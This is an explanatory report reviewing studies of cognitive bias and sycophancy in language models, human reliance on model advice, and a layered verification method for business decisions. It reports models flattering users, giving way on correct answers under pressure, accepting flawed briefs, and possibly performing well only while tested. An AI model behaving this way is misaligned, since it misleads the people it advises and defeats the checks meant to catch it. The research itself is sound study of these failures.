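Agents that search for evidence do worse. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested ten models on questions they answered by searching small collections of invented documents. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the order of two documents on the first page of results, one supporting the right name and the other a wrong name. In another, the agent's record already contained either ten search steps down a dead end or ten neutral steps of the same length. In the third, the user suggested a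 wrong answer and asked the agent to check it. The table gives the harm in percentage points for every model except Claude Fable 5, which had too many missing responses.

| Agent | More wrong answers when the wrong document comes first | Fewer changes of direction after a dead end | Accuracy lost to a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 15.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
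| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 7.5 | −1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 5.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 3.6 | 43.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 63.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 17.4 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 |

A wrong suggestion did no detectable harm to the three larger Claude models but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 42 points. Sol opened evidence against the suggestion in only 66 of 200 runs, and it never gave the suggested answer in those runs, so its weakness was in finding the evidence. The smaller GPT model, Luna, often included the suggested name in its search, and the keyword search then returned documents that mentioned that name. MiniMax M2.5 usually opened the opposing evidence but still gave the suggested answer in about 45% of those runs. Some of this effect may be deference to the user, which is sycophancy rather than confirmation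 bias.

The dead-end result resembles the sunk cost effect, but people stick with a failing course more when they feel responsible for it, and Xiao and Yu did not detect this in agents. They described the same past work either as the agent's own or as a previous assistant's, and the agents seem to have continued with it regardless of who had chosen it.

The order effect may be less alarming than it looks, because the experiment gave agents little evidence. They had three tool calls, so an agent that searched once and opened both documents had seen one source for each name and had no calls left. The sensible response was to report a conflict, which GLM-5 did in 89% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8%. When the researchers supplied all the relevant documents in full, order made no detectable difference for nine of the ten models. In the published example, however, three of those five documents support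 the right name, so the question was also easier.

### Overconfidence

Overconfidence means stating probabilities higher than the events' actual frequency. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was badly overconfident about which open conjectures it could solve, but overconfidence can disappear on simpler questions. Bini and colleagues asked ten questions about beliefs, two of which tested overconfidence, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, answered all ten rationally. Few studies give people and models the same questions and compare their confidence, so we can't say whether people or models are more overconfident in general.

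Models make some logical errors less often than people do. One is the conjunction fallacy, which is rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone. For example, someone might judge that a keen birdwatcher is more likely to be a lorry driver who belongs to a birdwatching club than to be a lorry driver. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Imannezhad and others in which GPT-5 made this error in 18.8% of judgements and people in 58.5%.

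### Biases with no close human match

In an experiment by Solomon Asch, people had to say which of several lines matched another in length, after actors had all given the same wrong answer. About a third of participants' answers followed the group. Bose ran a written version with five scripted participants on three open models. When the prompt presented the test as an ordinary task, the models almost never followed the group. When the prompt named the Asch experiment, the two Llama models still almost never did, but gpt-oss-120B followed the group 83.3% of the time, often after first stating the right answer.

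A person who knew about the experiment would presumably be less likely to follow the actors. The model may have recognised the experiment and reproduced its famous result, or it may have treated the name as an instruction to conform. Either way, a word in the prompt could trigger the bias. A business prompt could contain such a word by accident, for example by describing a committee as a case study in groupthink, although nobody appears to have tested this.

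Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain, was also reversed in Kraishan's tests. The average score of −0.586 was the largest shift of the six biases, but results varied so much across the five scenarios that the true average could be zero. Kraishan suggests that the models may have learned to maximise average winnings. If so, this tendency would help a firm that can absorb a loss of 10 million but endanger one that can't.

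### Recall or bias?

The Asch result supports a broader objection to these studies. Models are trained on text about the classic experiments and their results, so a human-like answer may reflect memorised information about people. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) reports that models can reproduce items from well-known psychological questionnaires, score responses to them and adjust their own answers to reach a target score.

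To test whether models were recalling known experiments, Bose ran each experiment in its textbook form and in a new form with the same structure but invented content. With a prompt that named the experiment and described the model as agreeable, Llama 3.3 70B followed the group 46.2% of the time when the task used the textbook lines but only 3.8% when it used invented strings of symbols. Recall would explain that drop, but gpt-oss-120B's rate fell only from 96.7% to 85.8%, and its anchoring was stronger on invented material. Xiao and Yu's documents were also invented, so no model could have remembered the answers. Recall therefore explains only some of the human-like results.

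Recall can also hide a bias. A model that has read a textbook explanation of the conjunction fallacy may avoid it in the textbook example but commit it in a business plan. Good results on famous problems, such as Gemini's ten out of ten, may therefore understate bias. Bose's conclusions about anchoring, framing and sunk cost are based on one open model, so the balance between recall and bias could be different in leading models.

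### What a bias costs: ordering stock

The newsvendor problem shows how much money a bias can lose. A shop orders stock before it knows demand, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300 units. Each unit sells for 12 and costs 3, and unsold units are worthless. One more unit earns 9 if it sells and loses 3 if it doesn't. The shop should keep adding units until the expected gain equals the expected loss. If *q* is the order, the chance that the last unit stays unsold is *q*/300, so:

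9 × (1 − *q*/300) = 3 × *q*/300, which gives *q* = 225

Average sales are *q* − *q*²/600, because the shop sometimes runs out and sometimes has stock left over. The expected profit is therefore:

12 × (*q* − *q*²/600) − 3*q* = 9*q* − *q*²/50

An order of 225 earns 1,012.5 on average. People tend to order too close to the average demand of 150. An order of 180, for example, earns 972, or 4% less. If each unit costs 9 instead, the expected profit is 3*q* − *q*²/50. The best order is then 75, which earns 112.5, and any order above 150 loses money on average.

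In *Large Language Newsvendor*, Liu, Chen and Zhong (2025) gave this problem to GPT-4, GPT-4o and LLaMA-8B for 15 rounds at a time, with demand from 1 to 300. The human figures come from an experiment published by Maurice Schweitzer and Gérard Cachon in 2000. The profits below are calculated by putting each average order into the formulas above.

| Decision-maker | Average order, cost 3 | Expected profit | Average order, cost 9 | Expected profit |
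|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 225 | 1,012.5 | 75 | 112.5 |
| GPT-4 | 182 | 976 | 175 | −89 |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 965 | 169 | −64 |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 893 | 158 | −27 |
| People | 177 | 966 | 134 | 43 |

GPT-4 did slightly better than people when the unit cost was 3. When the cost tripled, it barely changed its order and would have lost money, while people still made a profit. The models' orders also don't look like recall. At the higher cost, recalling the formula would have led to an order of 75, and recalling the human results would have led to an order of about 134.

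The models also adjusted their orders towards recent demand more than people did. After a large error, GPT-4o moved its next order towards the last round's demand in 83% to 100% of cases, compared with 17% to 38% for people. Since the prompt gave the full range of demand, the last round contained no useful information.

One difference favours the models. According to *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), their orders vary less from round to round than people's do. Because profit falls with the square of the distance from the best order, the average loss is:

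((average order − best order)² + variance of the orders) / 50

A shop that always orders 180 loses 40.5 per round compared with the best order. If its orders averaged 180 but had a standard deviation of 45, it would lose another 40.5. The expected profits in the table leave out this second loss, so they probably overstate people's profits more than models'.

In Liu and colleagues' study, when all levels of demand were equally likely, GPT-4o came close to the best order only if the prompt included the formula. Without it, GPT-4o was no better than people at the lower cost and much worse at the higher one. When demand was skewed, GPT-4o came close without the formula, but the best orders, 165 and 135, were already near the average demand. The paper's conclusion that GPT-4o was near-optimal therefore needs qualifying. Liu and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 suffered from "overthinking",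 but they did not test whether this caused its errors.

These results may not hold for current models. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, LLaMA-8B is small, and none was trained to work through a problem at length before answering. A model that can prove open conjectures should easily derive 225. In a real shop, however, the model would have to forecast the range of demand itself, and it could anchor that forecast on last month's sales even if it then applied the formula perfectly.

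### Does more reasoning help?

Psychologists often attribute biases to quick, intuitive judgement, which suggests that a model should be less biased if it reasons for longer. Kraishan compared reasoning models with versions that answer immediately and found no benefit. The reasoning models' shifts were on average 0.031 larger in absolute size, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.157). Bias also didn't reliably fall as models used more reasoning.

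However, the test covered only short reasoning. GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, even with a limit of 8,192, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 on any question. Results also differ across the earlier studies Jhang reviews. Some found less anchoring in reasoning models, but another found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models.

Newer models may also be less like people. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people complete classic decision tasks in conversation with a chatbot. The participants showed framing effects and a preference for the status quo, and some of these biases grew stronger after a mentally demanding conversation. Pilli and Nallur then asked models to predict each person's choices. GPT-4 models predicted the choices better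 than GPT-5 did and reproduced the biases more faithfully.

This measures how well a model predicts other people's biases, so it doesn't show that GPT-5 is less biased itself. That ability still matters for a product launch, because sales depend on customers who respond to framing and habit. A model that overestimates how rational customers are could wrongly predict how many will switch from a familiar product.

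### Where the biases come from

The most obvious source of these biases is the text that models learn from, since people's writing reflects their biases. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested this by swapping between models the data used later in training to teach them to follow instructions. The pattern of biases depended more on the original model than on the later data. This is good evidence that biases arise early in training, but it doesn't establish that models picked them up from human writers.

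Later training also affects models' biases. Bini and colleagues conjecture that human ratings make models' preferences more human-like because raters reward answers that resemble their own. Itzhak and others reported that training on instructions added biases that the original models lacked, but Hagendorff and others found that human-like errors in earlier GPT models had disappeared in ChatGPT. Kraishan's reversed framing effect might be an overcorrection from such training, but nobody has tested that explanation.

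A third proposal is that models give too much weight to certain positions in the prompt. Liu and colleagues use this to explain why GPT-4 and GPT-4o moved their orders toward the latest demand figure, but they infer it from the orders and the models' written explanations and don't test it directly. The strong preference for first options in *CogBias* fits the proposal better. Xiao and Yu's results complicate it, because document order mattered little once the models had the full text of every document. Position may affect an agent mainly by influencing which documents it opens and when it stops looking.

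### How far instructions remove bias

A warning can greatly reduce position bias. In *CogBias*, debiasing prompts brought a 40.5% improvement in a measure of how little the choice depends on position. But they made accuracy 4.4% worse on judgement questions, which covered anchoring and sunk cost among others. Huang and colleagues calculated both figures against a prompt that encouraged the bias, so the gain over an ordinary prompt could be smaller.

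In the same study, changing the models' internal activity directly reduced biased answers by 26% to 32%. Of the two models changed this way, one had almost no side effects, but the other's scores on other tasks fell by up to 19 percentage points. A firm that uses a commercial assistant can't make such changes.

Other instructions have had modest or uneven effects. In Bini and colleagues' tests, telling models to act as a rational investor made their answers somewhat more rational, but adding further useful information to that instruction did not reduce bias. When Kraishan asked models to restate every number in the prompt before answering, anchoring fell in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 from an average of 0.163, and the change wasn't quite statistically significant.

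Xiao and Yu told agents to search for evidence against their leading answer. When the agents had been given a wrong suggestion, this instruction raised GLM-5's accuracy by 30.1 points and Qwen3-Next's by 23.0. MiniMax M2.5 opened opposing evidence more often but became 10.5 points less accurate. Telling a model to look for more evidence can't be expected to help if it misjudges the evidence it already has.

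Asking for several estimates doesn't reliably help either. Averaging several guesses from one person can improve accuracy, so Jhang asked models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for five weighted estimates instead of one. The benefits were inconsistent across biases and models. In a later experiment, asking for weights increased errors by 2 to 4 percentage points. The five estimates are not independent, because the model writes them all in one reply and each is influenced by those before it.

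The largest reported gains come from rewriting the prompt. *Cognitive Debiasing Large Language Models for Decision-Making* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called self-adaptive cognitive debiasing, in which the model checks each sentence of the prompt for bias, identifies the type of bias and rewrites the prompt, repeating these steps until it finds nothing more to correct. On questions about whether central bank statements favoured higher or lower interest rates, this raised GPT-4o's average accuracy from 61.5% to 95.0%. Simply asking the model to rewrite the prompt raised it to 92.5%, so most of the gain didn't require the three steps.

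The researchers had added the biases as separate sentences, such as a claim that most people chose the wrong option. A model can delete a sentence like that without losing anything. Another added sentence threatened severe punishment for one kind of mistake and none for the other. Deleting it improves accuracy, but in a real decision the adviser needs to know how much worse one mistake is than the other. The firm's break-even chance of one third depends on that difference. A biased market report would be harder to repair, since its slant may lie in what it leaves out.

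For the launch, the firm can avoid some of these problems by leaving its own estimate out of the prompt. It can also run a small paired test by asking for the probability several times in new conversations, half with the manager's figure and half without. If the average is 30% without the figure and 45% with it, including the figure has raised the estimate above the break-even probability. The test doesn't show whether 30% is accurate.

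## What happens when people and models decide together?

A manager who already favours a launch will probably say so when asking a model about it. This could start a loop in which the model agrees and adds fluent arguments, the manager grows more confident, and their conversation covers fewer alternatives. The manager would then ask the next question with a firmer view than before.

Researchers have tested each of these steps, but mostly separately and with different people, models and tasks. There is strong evidence that models agree too readily, fairly good evidence that agreement can raise confidence, and weak evidence that people end up considering fewer options.

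### How often models give way

Researchers measure sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy, in different ways. As *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) points out, some count agreement with false statements, while others count support for a user's politics or for their side in a quarrel. Rates from different studies therefore can't be compared directly.

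Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. Without added instructions, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on a set of questions about language technology. When the researchers told it to put accuracy before agreement, the rate fell to 54.8%. Even a model that ignored users' views would often agree with them, so the 17-point gap is a better guide to sycophancy than the 71.7%. In another test, a simulated user kept arguing against the model's answers to factual questions. The model's final answers were right 59.6% of the time by default and 81.9% of the time with the instruction. A firm could add this instruction to its own prompts at no cost.

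Anthropic looked for sycophancy in real conversations with its Claude models from March and April 2026. An automatic classifier found it in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality (results quoted in Willison, 2026). These figures come from a company evaluating its own product. Anthropic also reports that Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationships, so training can reduce the problem.

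A model isn't always wrong to give way when a user objects, because the user may be right. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) separates regressive sycophancy, in which a model drops a right answer under pressure, from progressive sycophancy, in which it drops a wrong answer for a right one. Suppose a model is right 80 times in 100 and a user objects to every answer. If the model abandons a tenth of its right answers, it loses eight, so it must correct eight of its 20 wrong answers to stay as accurate as before. Studies disagree about whether models manage this. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that models corrected more answers than they wrongly abandoned when they had enough room to reason, while *Not One Belief* (2026) found that objections without any content led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones.

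Business briefs can contain errors that a good adviser would question. Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026), in *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, planted one flaw in each of three briefs:

- A company wanted "broad market adoption" for a product meant to relieve a worldwide loneliness epidemic, and defined it as 100 users in the first month.
- A firm wanted to move half of its bottle customers to tubes while keeping bottle sales at 100% of their current level.
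- A manager told the model to invent a cause for an incident report.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 challenged all three flaws, and DeepSeek 3.2 accepted all three. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only the 100-user target. GPT-5.1 also accepted that target, but it refused to invent a cause, and it noticed that the sales goal was impossible but tried to work around it. Each flaw was tested with only one brief, so the results are not enough to rank the models, and newer versions have replaced most of them. Still, three of the four accepted the 100-user target, which was badly chosen but neither impossible nor illegal. A launch plan is more likely to contain a badly chosen target than an order to commit fraud.

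The same researchers had Gemini advise on 30 ambiguous briefs, before and after management experts cleared up the ambiguities. On a five-point scale, its score for respecting the brief's constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53, but its score for giving advice that a manager could act on barely changed. Advice on an ambiguous brief may therefore look as ready to use as advice on a clear one. However, another model gave these scores, and its ratings of how easily a manager could act on the advice did not closely match human managers' ratings.

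### Why training rewards agreement

A slight preference among the people who rate replies can produce a strong tendency to agree. Suppose two replies are equally good except that one agrees with the user, and raters choose the agreeable one 55% of the time. A reward model trained on such choices typically scores the replies so that the gap between them equals the logarithm of the odds:

reward gap = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2

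Training then pushes the model towards higher rewards, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from its earlier behaviour. When the two balance, training has multiplied the odds of the agreeable reply by *e* to the power 0.2/β. If β is 0.1, this factor is about 7.4, so a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 88% of the time afterwards.

People do seem to prefer sycophantic models. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated themselves 13% more likely to return to a sycophantic model for similar questions. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss policy questions and another 198 get feedback on their emails, each using one of four versions of an assistant. Participants found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the others, although the emails it helped with were about as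 good. Versions told to be more agreeable than the default got no better ratings. Users may therefore dislike being contradicted more than they enjoy extra flattery.

Preference ratings may not be the only reason models abandon their answers when challenged. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families at successive stages of training. Models rarely abandoned a stated answer when challenged before post-training, but every version did so afterwards. Post-training usually begins by training models to imitate example replies, before any preference ratings are used, so the habit may start at that stage.

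### From agreement to confidence

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) came closest to testing the whole loop. Its 557 participants did a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. Each participant told a chatbot running GPT-5.1 their guess and how likely they thought it was to be right, and the chatbot replied with another sequence. After three rounds, the researchers compared groups whose chatbots had chosen sequences in different ways.

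| How the chatbot chose sequences | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instruction (default GPT-5.1) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

In an experiment where people tried to find the rule behind number sequences, those who used the default chatbot did about as badly as those whose chatbot deliberately confirmed their guesses, and both groups became more confident. Someone who guesses "numbers going up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has learned very little but feels encouraged. Praise doesn't seem to explain the result, because 11.8% of participants whose chatbot was told to flatter them found the rule.

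Random examples worked about twice as well as contradiction. When a chatbot tries to contradict a person's guess, the guess still determines what the person sees. This is a reason for caution about Jadad's idea that person and model should keep challenging each other.

Batista and Griffiths show mathematically that even a perfectly rational person can be misled this way if they are wrong about where the evidence comes from. Suppose the manager starts with the correct 25% chance for the launch, or odds of 1 to 3, and asks the model for reasons the launch could succeed. The manager assumes that the model is twice as likely to find a good reason for a product that will succeed as for one that will fail. One good reason then raises the odds to 2 to 3, or 40%, which is above the break-even chance of one third. A second raises them to 4 to 3, or 57%. But if the model could have found two good reasons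 for almost any product, they are not evidence that this one will succeed, and the chance is still 25%.

The puzzle was abstract, had no real stakes and took most people about five minutes. Participants also dropped out before the final confidence rating more often when the examples were random (16.1%) than when the examples confirmed the guess (1.8%), which could have distorted the comparison.

Studies of people's real opinions have had mixed results. Batista and Griffiths cite a 2025 study by Rathje and others in which short conversations with a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. But when Naveed and Fain's participants discussed questions such as a four-day working week, which version of the assistant they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their minds. Those who used the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence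 than those who used the default. In both this study and the puzzle, independent assistants lowered people's confidence more clearly than agreeable ones raised it.

### Does the conversation narrow the options?

The best study to count the considerations people raise suggests the opposite. *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints* (Kanis and colleagues, 2026) analysed responses from 348 people who had held jobs with responsibility for business strategy. Participants watched pitch videos for two Kickstarter products, a water-filter bottle that had succeeded and a charging device that had failed. They listed the pros and cons of each and chose the one they thought more likely to succeed. Some could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, and some had only three minutes per product.

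Under time pressure, people with the chatbot covered an average of 4.15 categories of consideration, such as costs or market size, compared with 3.23 for people without it. With unlimited time, the gap was much larger, at 9.42 against 4.10. However, the researchers had told the chatbot to list pros and cons under the same categories they later counted, so the design encouraged longer lists. The study also doesn't show whether the chatbot helps people consider more options, because everyone chose between the same two products.

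The extra factors did not clearly improve the choice. Under time pressure, 64.8% of the 71 chatbot users picked the right product, compared with 54.3% of the 105 people without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −4 to +25 percentage points, so a large benefit is still possible. Because the study used only one pair of products, the result may also depend more on the particular water bottles than on foresight. Chatbot users reported more information overload and less ownership of their analysis.

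Long advice can still be narrow in content. In *Biased Echoes*, Winder, Hildebrand and Hartmann (2025) found that investment advice from language models increased all five kinds of portfolio risk they measured, including concentration in particular countries and industries and chasing recent trends. Instructions designed to remove the biases only partly worked. A riskier portfolio can still earn more, so investors who followed the advice wouldn't necessarily lose money. But private investors often have the same biases, and such advice would do little to correct someone who already favours investments that did well last year.

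### Following a wrong answer

A person can also follow the model too readily. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) call adopting a model's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". Their three experiments at the Wharton School, with 1,372 participants in total, used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult a GPT-4o chatbot, which had hidden instructions to give the correct answer to some questions and the tempting one to others, with a short explanation either way.

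In the first experiment, with 359 people, those with access to the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the questions. When they consulted it, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. Average confidence was 77.0% among people with access and 65.3% among people without, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

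Surrender reduced accuracy less than these figures suggest, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer anyway. People without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with it scored 71.0% on questions where it was right and 31.5% where it was wrong, or about 51% overall if it was right half the time. If people had used it in the same way, even a chatbot that was right only 37% of the time would have left them slightly better off. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible. The bigger problem was that people's confidence rose more than their accuracy, and was not significantly lower among those who happened to receive more wrong answers.

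A current model would rarely get these questions wrong unless someone had set it up to do so. The 79.8% therefore measures how people respond to wrong advice, not how often they receive it. Participants could also have checked the answers with a little algebra, which isn't possible with a model's estimate for a launch.

### Clinicians who answered first

People may rely on a model less when they have to commit to an answer before seeing its advice. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, August 2026) reports an experiment with 162 people who said they had medical training or clinical experience. Participants answered questions from the US medical licensing examination and could revise each answer after reading a model's analysis of the question. The researchers collected 939 responses using eight models, ranging from GPT-5.1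 to small open models.

On average across the models, participants changed an incorrect answer to a correct one in 17.3% of cases and a correct answer to an incorrect one in 2.81%. Overall accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%.

| Model | Model's own accuracy | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.7% | 25.6% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 85.1% | 22.2% | 3.7% |
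| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.8% | 14.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.1% | 10.7% | 2.7% |

The two remaining models, both variants of the small Llama model, were right about half the time, and one of them had the highest rate of harmful changes, 6.6%. The average net effect is positive unless a harmful change does more than about six times as much harm as a helpful change does good. That can happen in medicine, where abandoning the right treatment may kill a patient, while correcting a minor error saves a few hours.

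The participants still did worse than the models, whose own answers were right in 65.0% of cases, 7.5 points more than the participants' final answers. The main reason was that participants relied on the models too little. They switched to the right answer only 36.4% of the time when they were wrong and the model was right, and switched to a wrong answer 10.3% of the time when they were right and the model was wrong.

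Managers may underuse good advice in the same way. Ozturk Birim and colleagues cite studies in which algorithmic advice made up 25% to 30% of managers' final decisions. Suppose a manager puts the launch's chance of success at 50% and a model correctly puts it at 25%. If the manager gives the model's estimate a weight of 30%, the combined estimate is 42.5%, and the manager still launches.

Cheng and colleagues attribute the harmful changes to how the models presented information. One participant had correctly chosen to leave a patient's earwax alone, then changed the answer because the model raised the possibility of undiagnosed hearing loss. But explanations given afterwards are weak evidence of what caused a change. The researchers' follow-up also suggests that wording matters little in strong models. They had a model play a rational and a biased decision-maker, and gave both roles the same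 facts as worded by different models. The two disagreed in 14.6% of cases with text from Llama 3.1 8B, but in only about 1% with text from GPT-5.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

No group reconsidered its answers without reading an analysis, so reconsidering alone may explain some of the changes in both directions. Participants' low initial accuracy suggests that experienced doctors might respond differently.

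### When a pair beats its better member

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when that was the person, and to fall short when it was the AI.

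Most of those systems predate today's language models, but the newer evidence looks similar. The clinical participants did better with the models than on their own, but worse than the models alone. In the Kickstarter tournament, combining the best investor's ranking with Gemini's produced a worse ranking than Gemini's alone. Ozturk Birim and colleagues also cite field experiments in which working with AI raised productivity by up to 50%. Those experiments don't contradict the meta-analysis, because they compare teams with people working alone.

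Whether a person adds anything depends on telling the model's wrong answers from its right ones. Suppose a model advises on 100 proposals, saying launch or hold, and is right about 80 of them. A reviewer can overrule it, which turns a wrong answer into a right one and a right answer into a wrong one. If the reviewer overrules a share *w* of the wrong answers and a share *r* of the right ones:

correct decisions = 80 × (1 − *r*) + 20 × *w*

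A reviewer who can't tell the model's 80 right answers from its 20 wrong ones might overrule a quarter of each. That leaves 60 + 5 = 65 correct decisions, 15 fewer than the model alone. A reviewer who overrules only 10% of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones ends up with 72 + 12 = 84.

If a model is right 80 times in 100, a reviewer who can overrule it improves accuracy only if they are more than four times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. For a model that is right 95 times in 100, they must be more than 19 times as likely. A reviewer who improved the results of last year's model can therefore worsen those of a more accurate model this year, even if the reviewer hasn't changed.

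Shaw and Nave's experiments give some idea of whether people can meet this standard. In the third, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. The last column below shows what would happen to the 100 proposals in the example if people behaved as each group did.

| Group | Wrong answers overruled | Right answers overruled | Correct decisions out of 100 |
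|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% | 78.2 |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% | 74.1 |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 82.2 |

Only the group with rewards and feedback would have beaten the model's score of 80. Even that group's estimated score is somewhat generous, because the trick questions were open-ended and people who rejected a wrong answer sometimes replaced it with another wrong one.

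The experiment changed rewards and feedback together, so it's unclear which of them helped. A firm can easily reward managers for good judgement, but it can't tell them within seconds, as happened in the experiment, whether they were right to overrule a model on a launch.

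## What is the five-layer architecture for high-stakes decisions, and what supports it?

A firm can also change how its managers work with a model before they commit the 10 million. Alejandro Jadad, a physician and epidemiologist known for a scale that grades the quality of clinical trials, proposed one way to do this in *Making LLMs Reliable When It Matters Most*, posted online on 10 November 2025. The method is a form of layered verification, which means applying several checks in turn to one judgement. It consists of prompts, questions and stopping rules, and works with ordinary commercial models.

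Jadad aims to prevent avoidable errors at the commitment point, such as trusting an invented market figure or going ahead because of money already spent. The procedure isn't meant to guarantee that a launch succeeds. The idea comes partly from collaborative decision-making in medicine, in which people facing an irreversible treatment agree on their aims, state what is uncertain and watch for known errors of judgement.

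The aim is what Jadad calls a partnership state, in which the person and the model keep challenging each other instead of agreeing. The opposite is performance mode, in which the model still writes polished text but no longer questions the user's assumptions. Jadad calls much of the preparation "calibration", meaning getting the model ready with a series of prompts. This is unrelated to the calibration of forecasts.

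### Four prompts to set up a session

The opening prompt is about 4,000 words long. It describes the person's expertise and way of thinking, lists the errors that the person and the model each tend to make, and instructs the model to put candour before comfort. A second prompt turns this into rules of behaviour. The model should not hedge, agree automatically or ask a string of questions instead of reasoning, and it should act on corrections immediately.

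The third prompt explains how to resume work in a new session, because the model loses the partnership state whenever a session ends. The last prompt describes the decision. For the launch, it would give the cost, the possible return, the evidence of demand and the date the firm has to sign its leases. Over the next three to five exchanges, the person answers the model's questions and checks that it has understood.

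### The five layers applied to a launch

The layers then apply for the rest of the session. Jadad did not study this launch, so the last column only gives examples of questions that might be asked at each layer.

| Layer | What it guards against | Possible questions about the launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-protection | Each partner's own usual errors | Is the manager counting the 4 million already spent on development? Is the model drafting a sales plan before anyone has shown that customers will buy? |
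| 2. Cross-protection | One partner's errors reinforcing the other's | Did the model raise its estimate because the manager mentioned a guess of 60%? |
| 3. Mutual protection | Reasoning that nobody challenges | What evidence supports a 45% chance of success over 25%? Why does the manager expect a return of 30 million? |
| 4. Relationship protection | Faults in the partnership, such as false agreement | Have both become more confident in the past hour without any new evidence? |
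| 5. Beneficiary protection | Harm to people outside the conversation | What happens to new staff, customers and lenders if the product fails? |

A good planning meeting would cover many of these questions anyway. The second and fourth layers are more distinctive because they treat the conversation itself as a possible source of error.

None of the layers improves the probability estimate, though. If neither the manager nor the model knows that a large rival is about to enter the market, they can go through all five layers and still put the chance at 45%. The same two participants carry out every check, so the layers are prone to correlated errors, where several checks tend to fail on the same cases.

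Jadad's definitions are also inconsistent. In the main text, the second layer stops one partner's errors from reinforcing the other's, and in the third the partners challenge each other. In the summary table, the partners monitor each other in the second layer and monitor the state of the partnership in the third, a function that overlaps with the fourth layer. A researcher who wanted to test the third layer's contribution by removing it would first have to choose between these definitions.

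### The seven-step sequence

The four prompts put models into a partnership state but did not keep them there under pressure. Jadad therefore added a sequence of seven steps:

1. An overview gives both partners a shared vocabulary for the layers and their purpose.
2. Records of particular earlier sessions remind the model of better work.
3. The person gives the 4,000-word prompt again.
4. A continuation prompt lists the signs of relapse and the corrections the person will use.
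5. A briefing contrasts partnership with performance mode, using concrete examples.
6. The model reads first-person accounts from earlier sessions with the same family of models.
7. The person tests the model with missing information, ambiguity, time pressure and direct challenge.

Only the last step checks what the model does. Jadad counts a session as a partnership only if the model repeatedly shows the right behaviour, such as admitting uncertainty or resisting flattery, rather than just promising it.

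This is a sensible rule, but the first six steps describe to the model in detail what the tester hopes to see. Jadad concedes that a sufficiently capable model could imitate partnership perfectly, but argues that good behaviour under stress is enough for practical purposes. That is reasonable if the test resembles the real decision, but a model that reports a missing sales figure during a test might still invent one two hours later.

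### Signs of relapse and rules for stopping

Jadad assumes that the model will constantly drift back towards pleasing the user, so every few exchanges the user checks for signs of this, such as flattery, reflexive agreement, hedging, needless explanation, repeated reassurance and strings of questions. The user answers with a short correction, such as "Challenge this directly", and the model should change its behaviour without a long apology. If the signs persist after three corrections, the user ends the session and starts the next one from a handover note.

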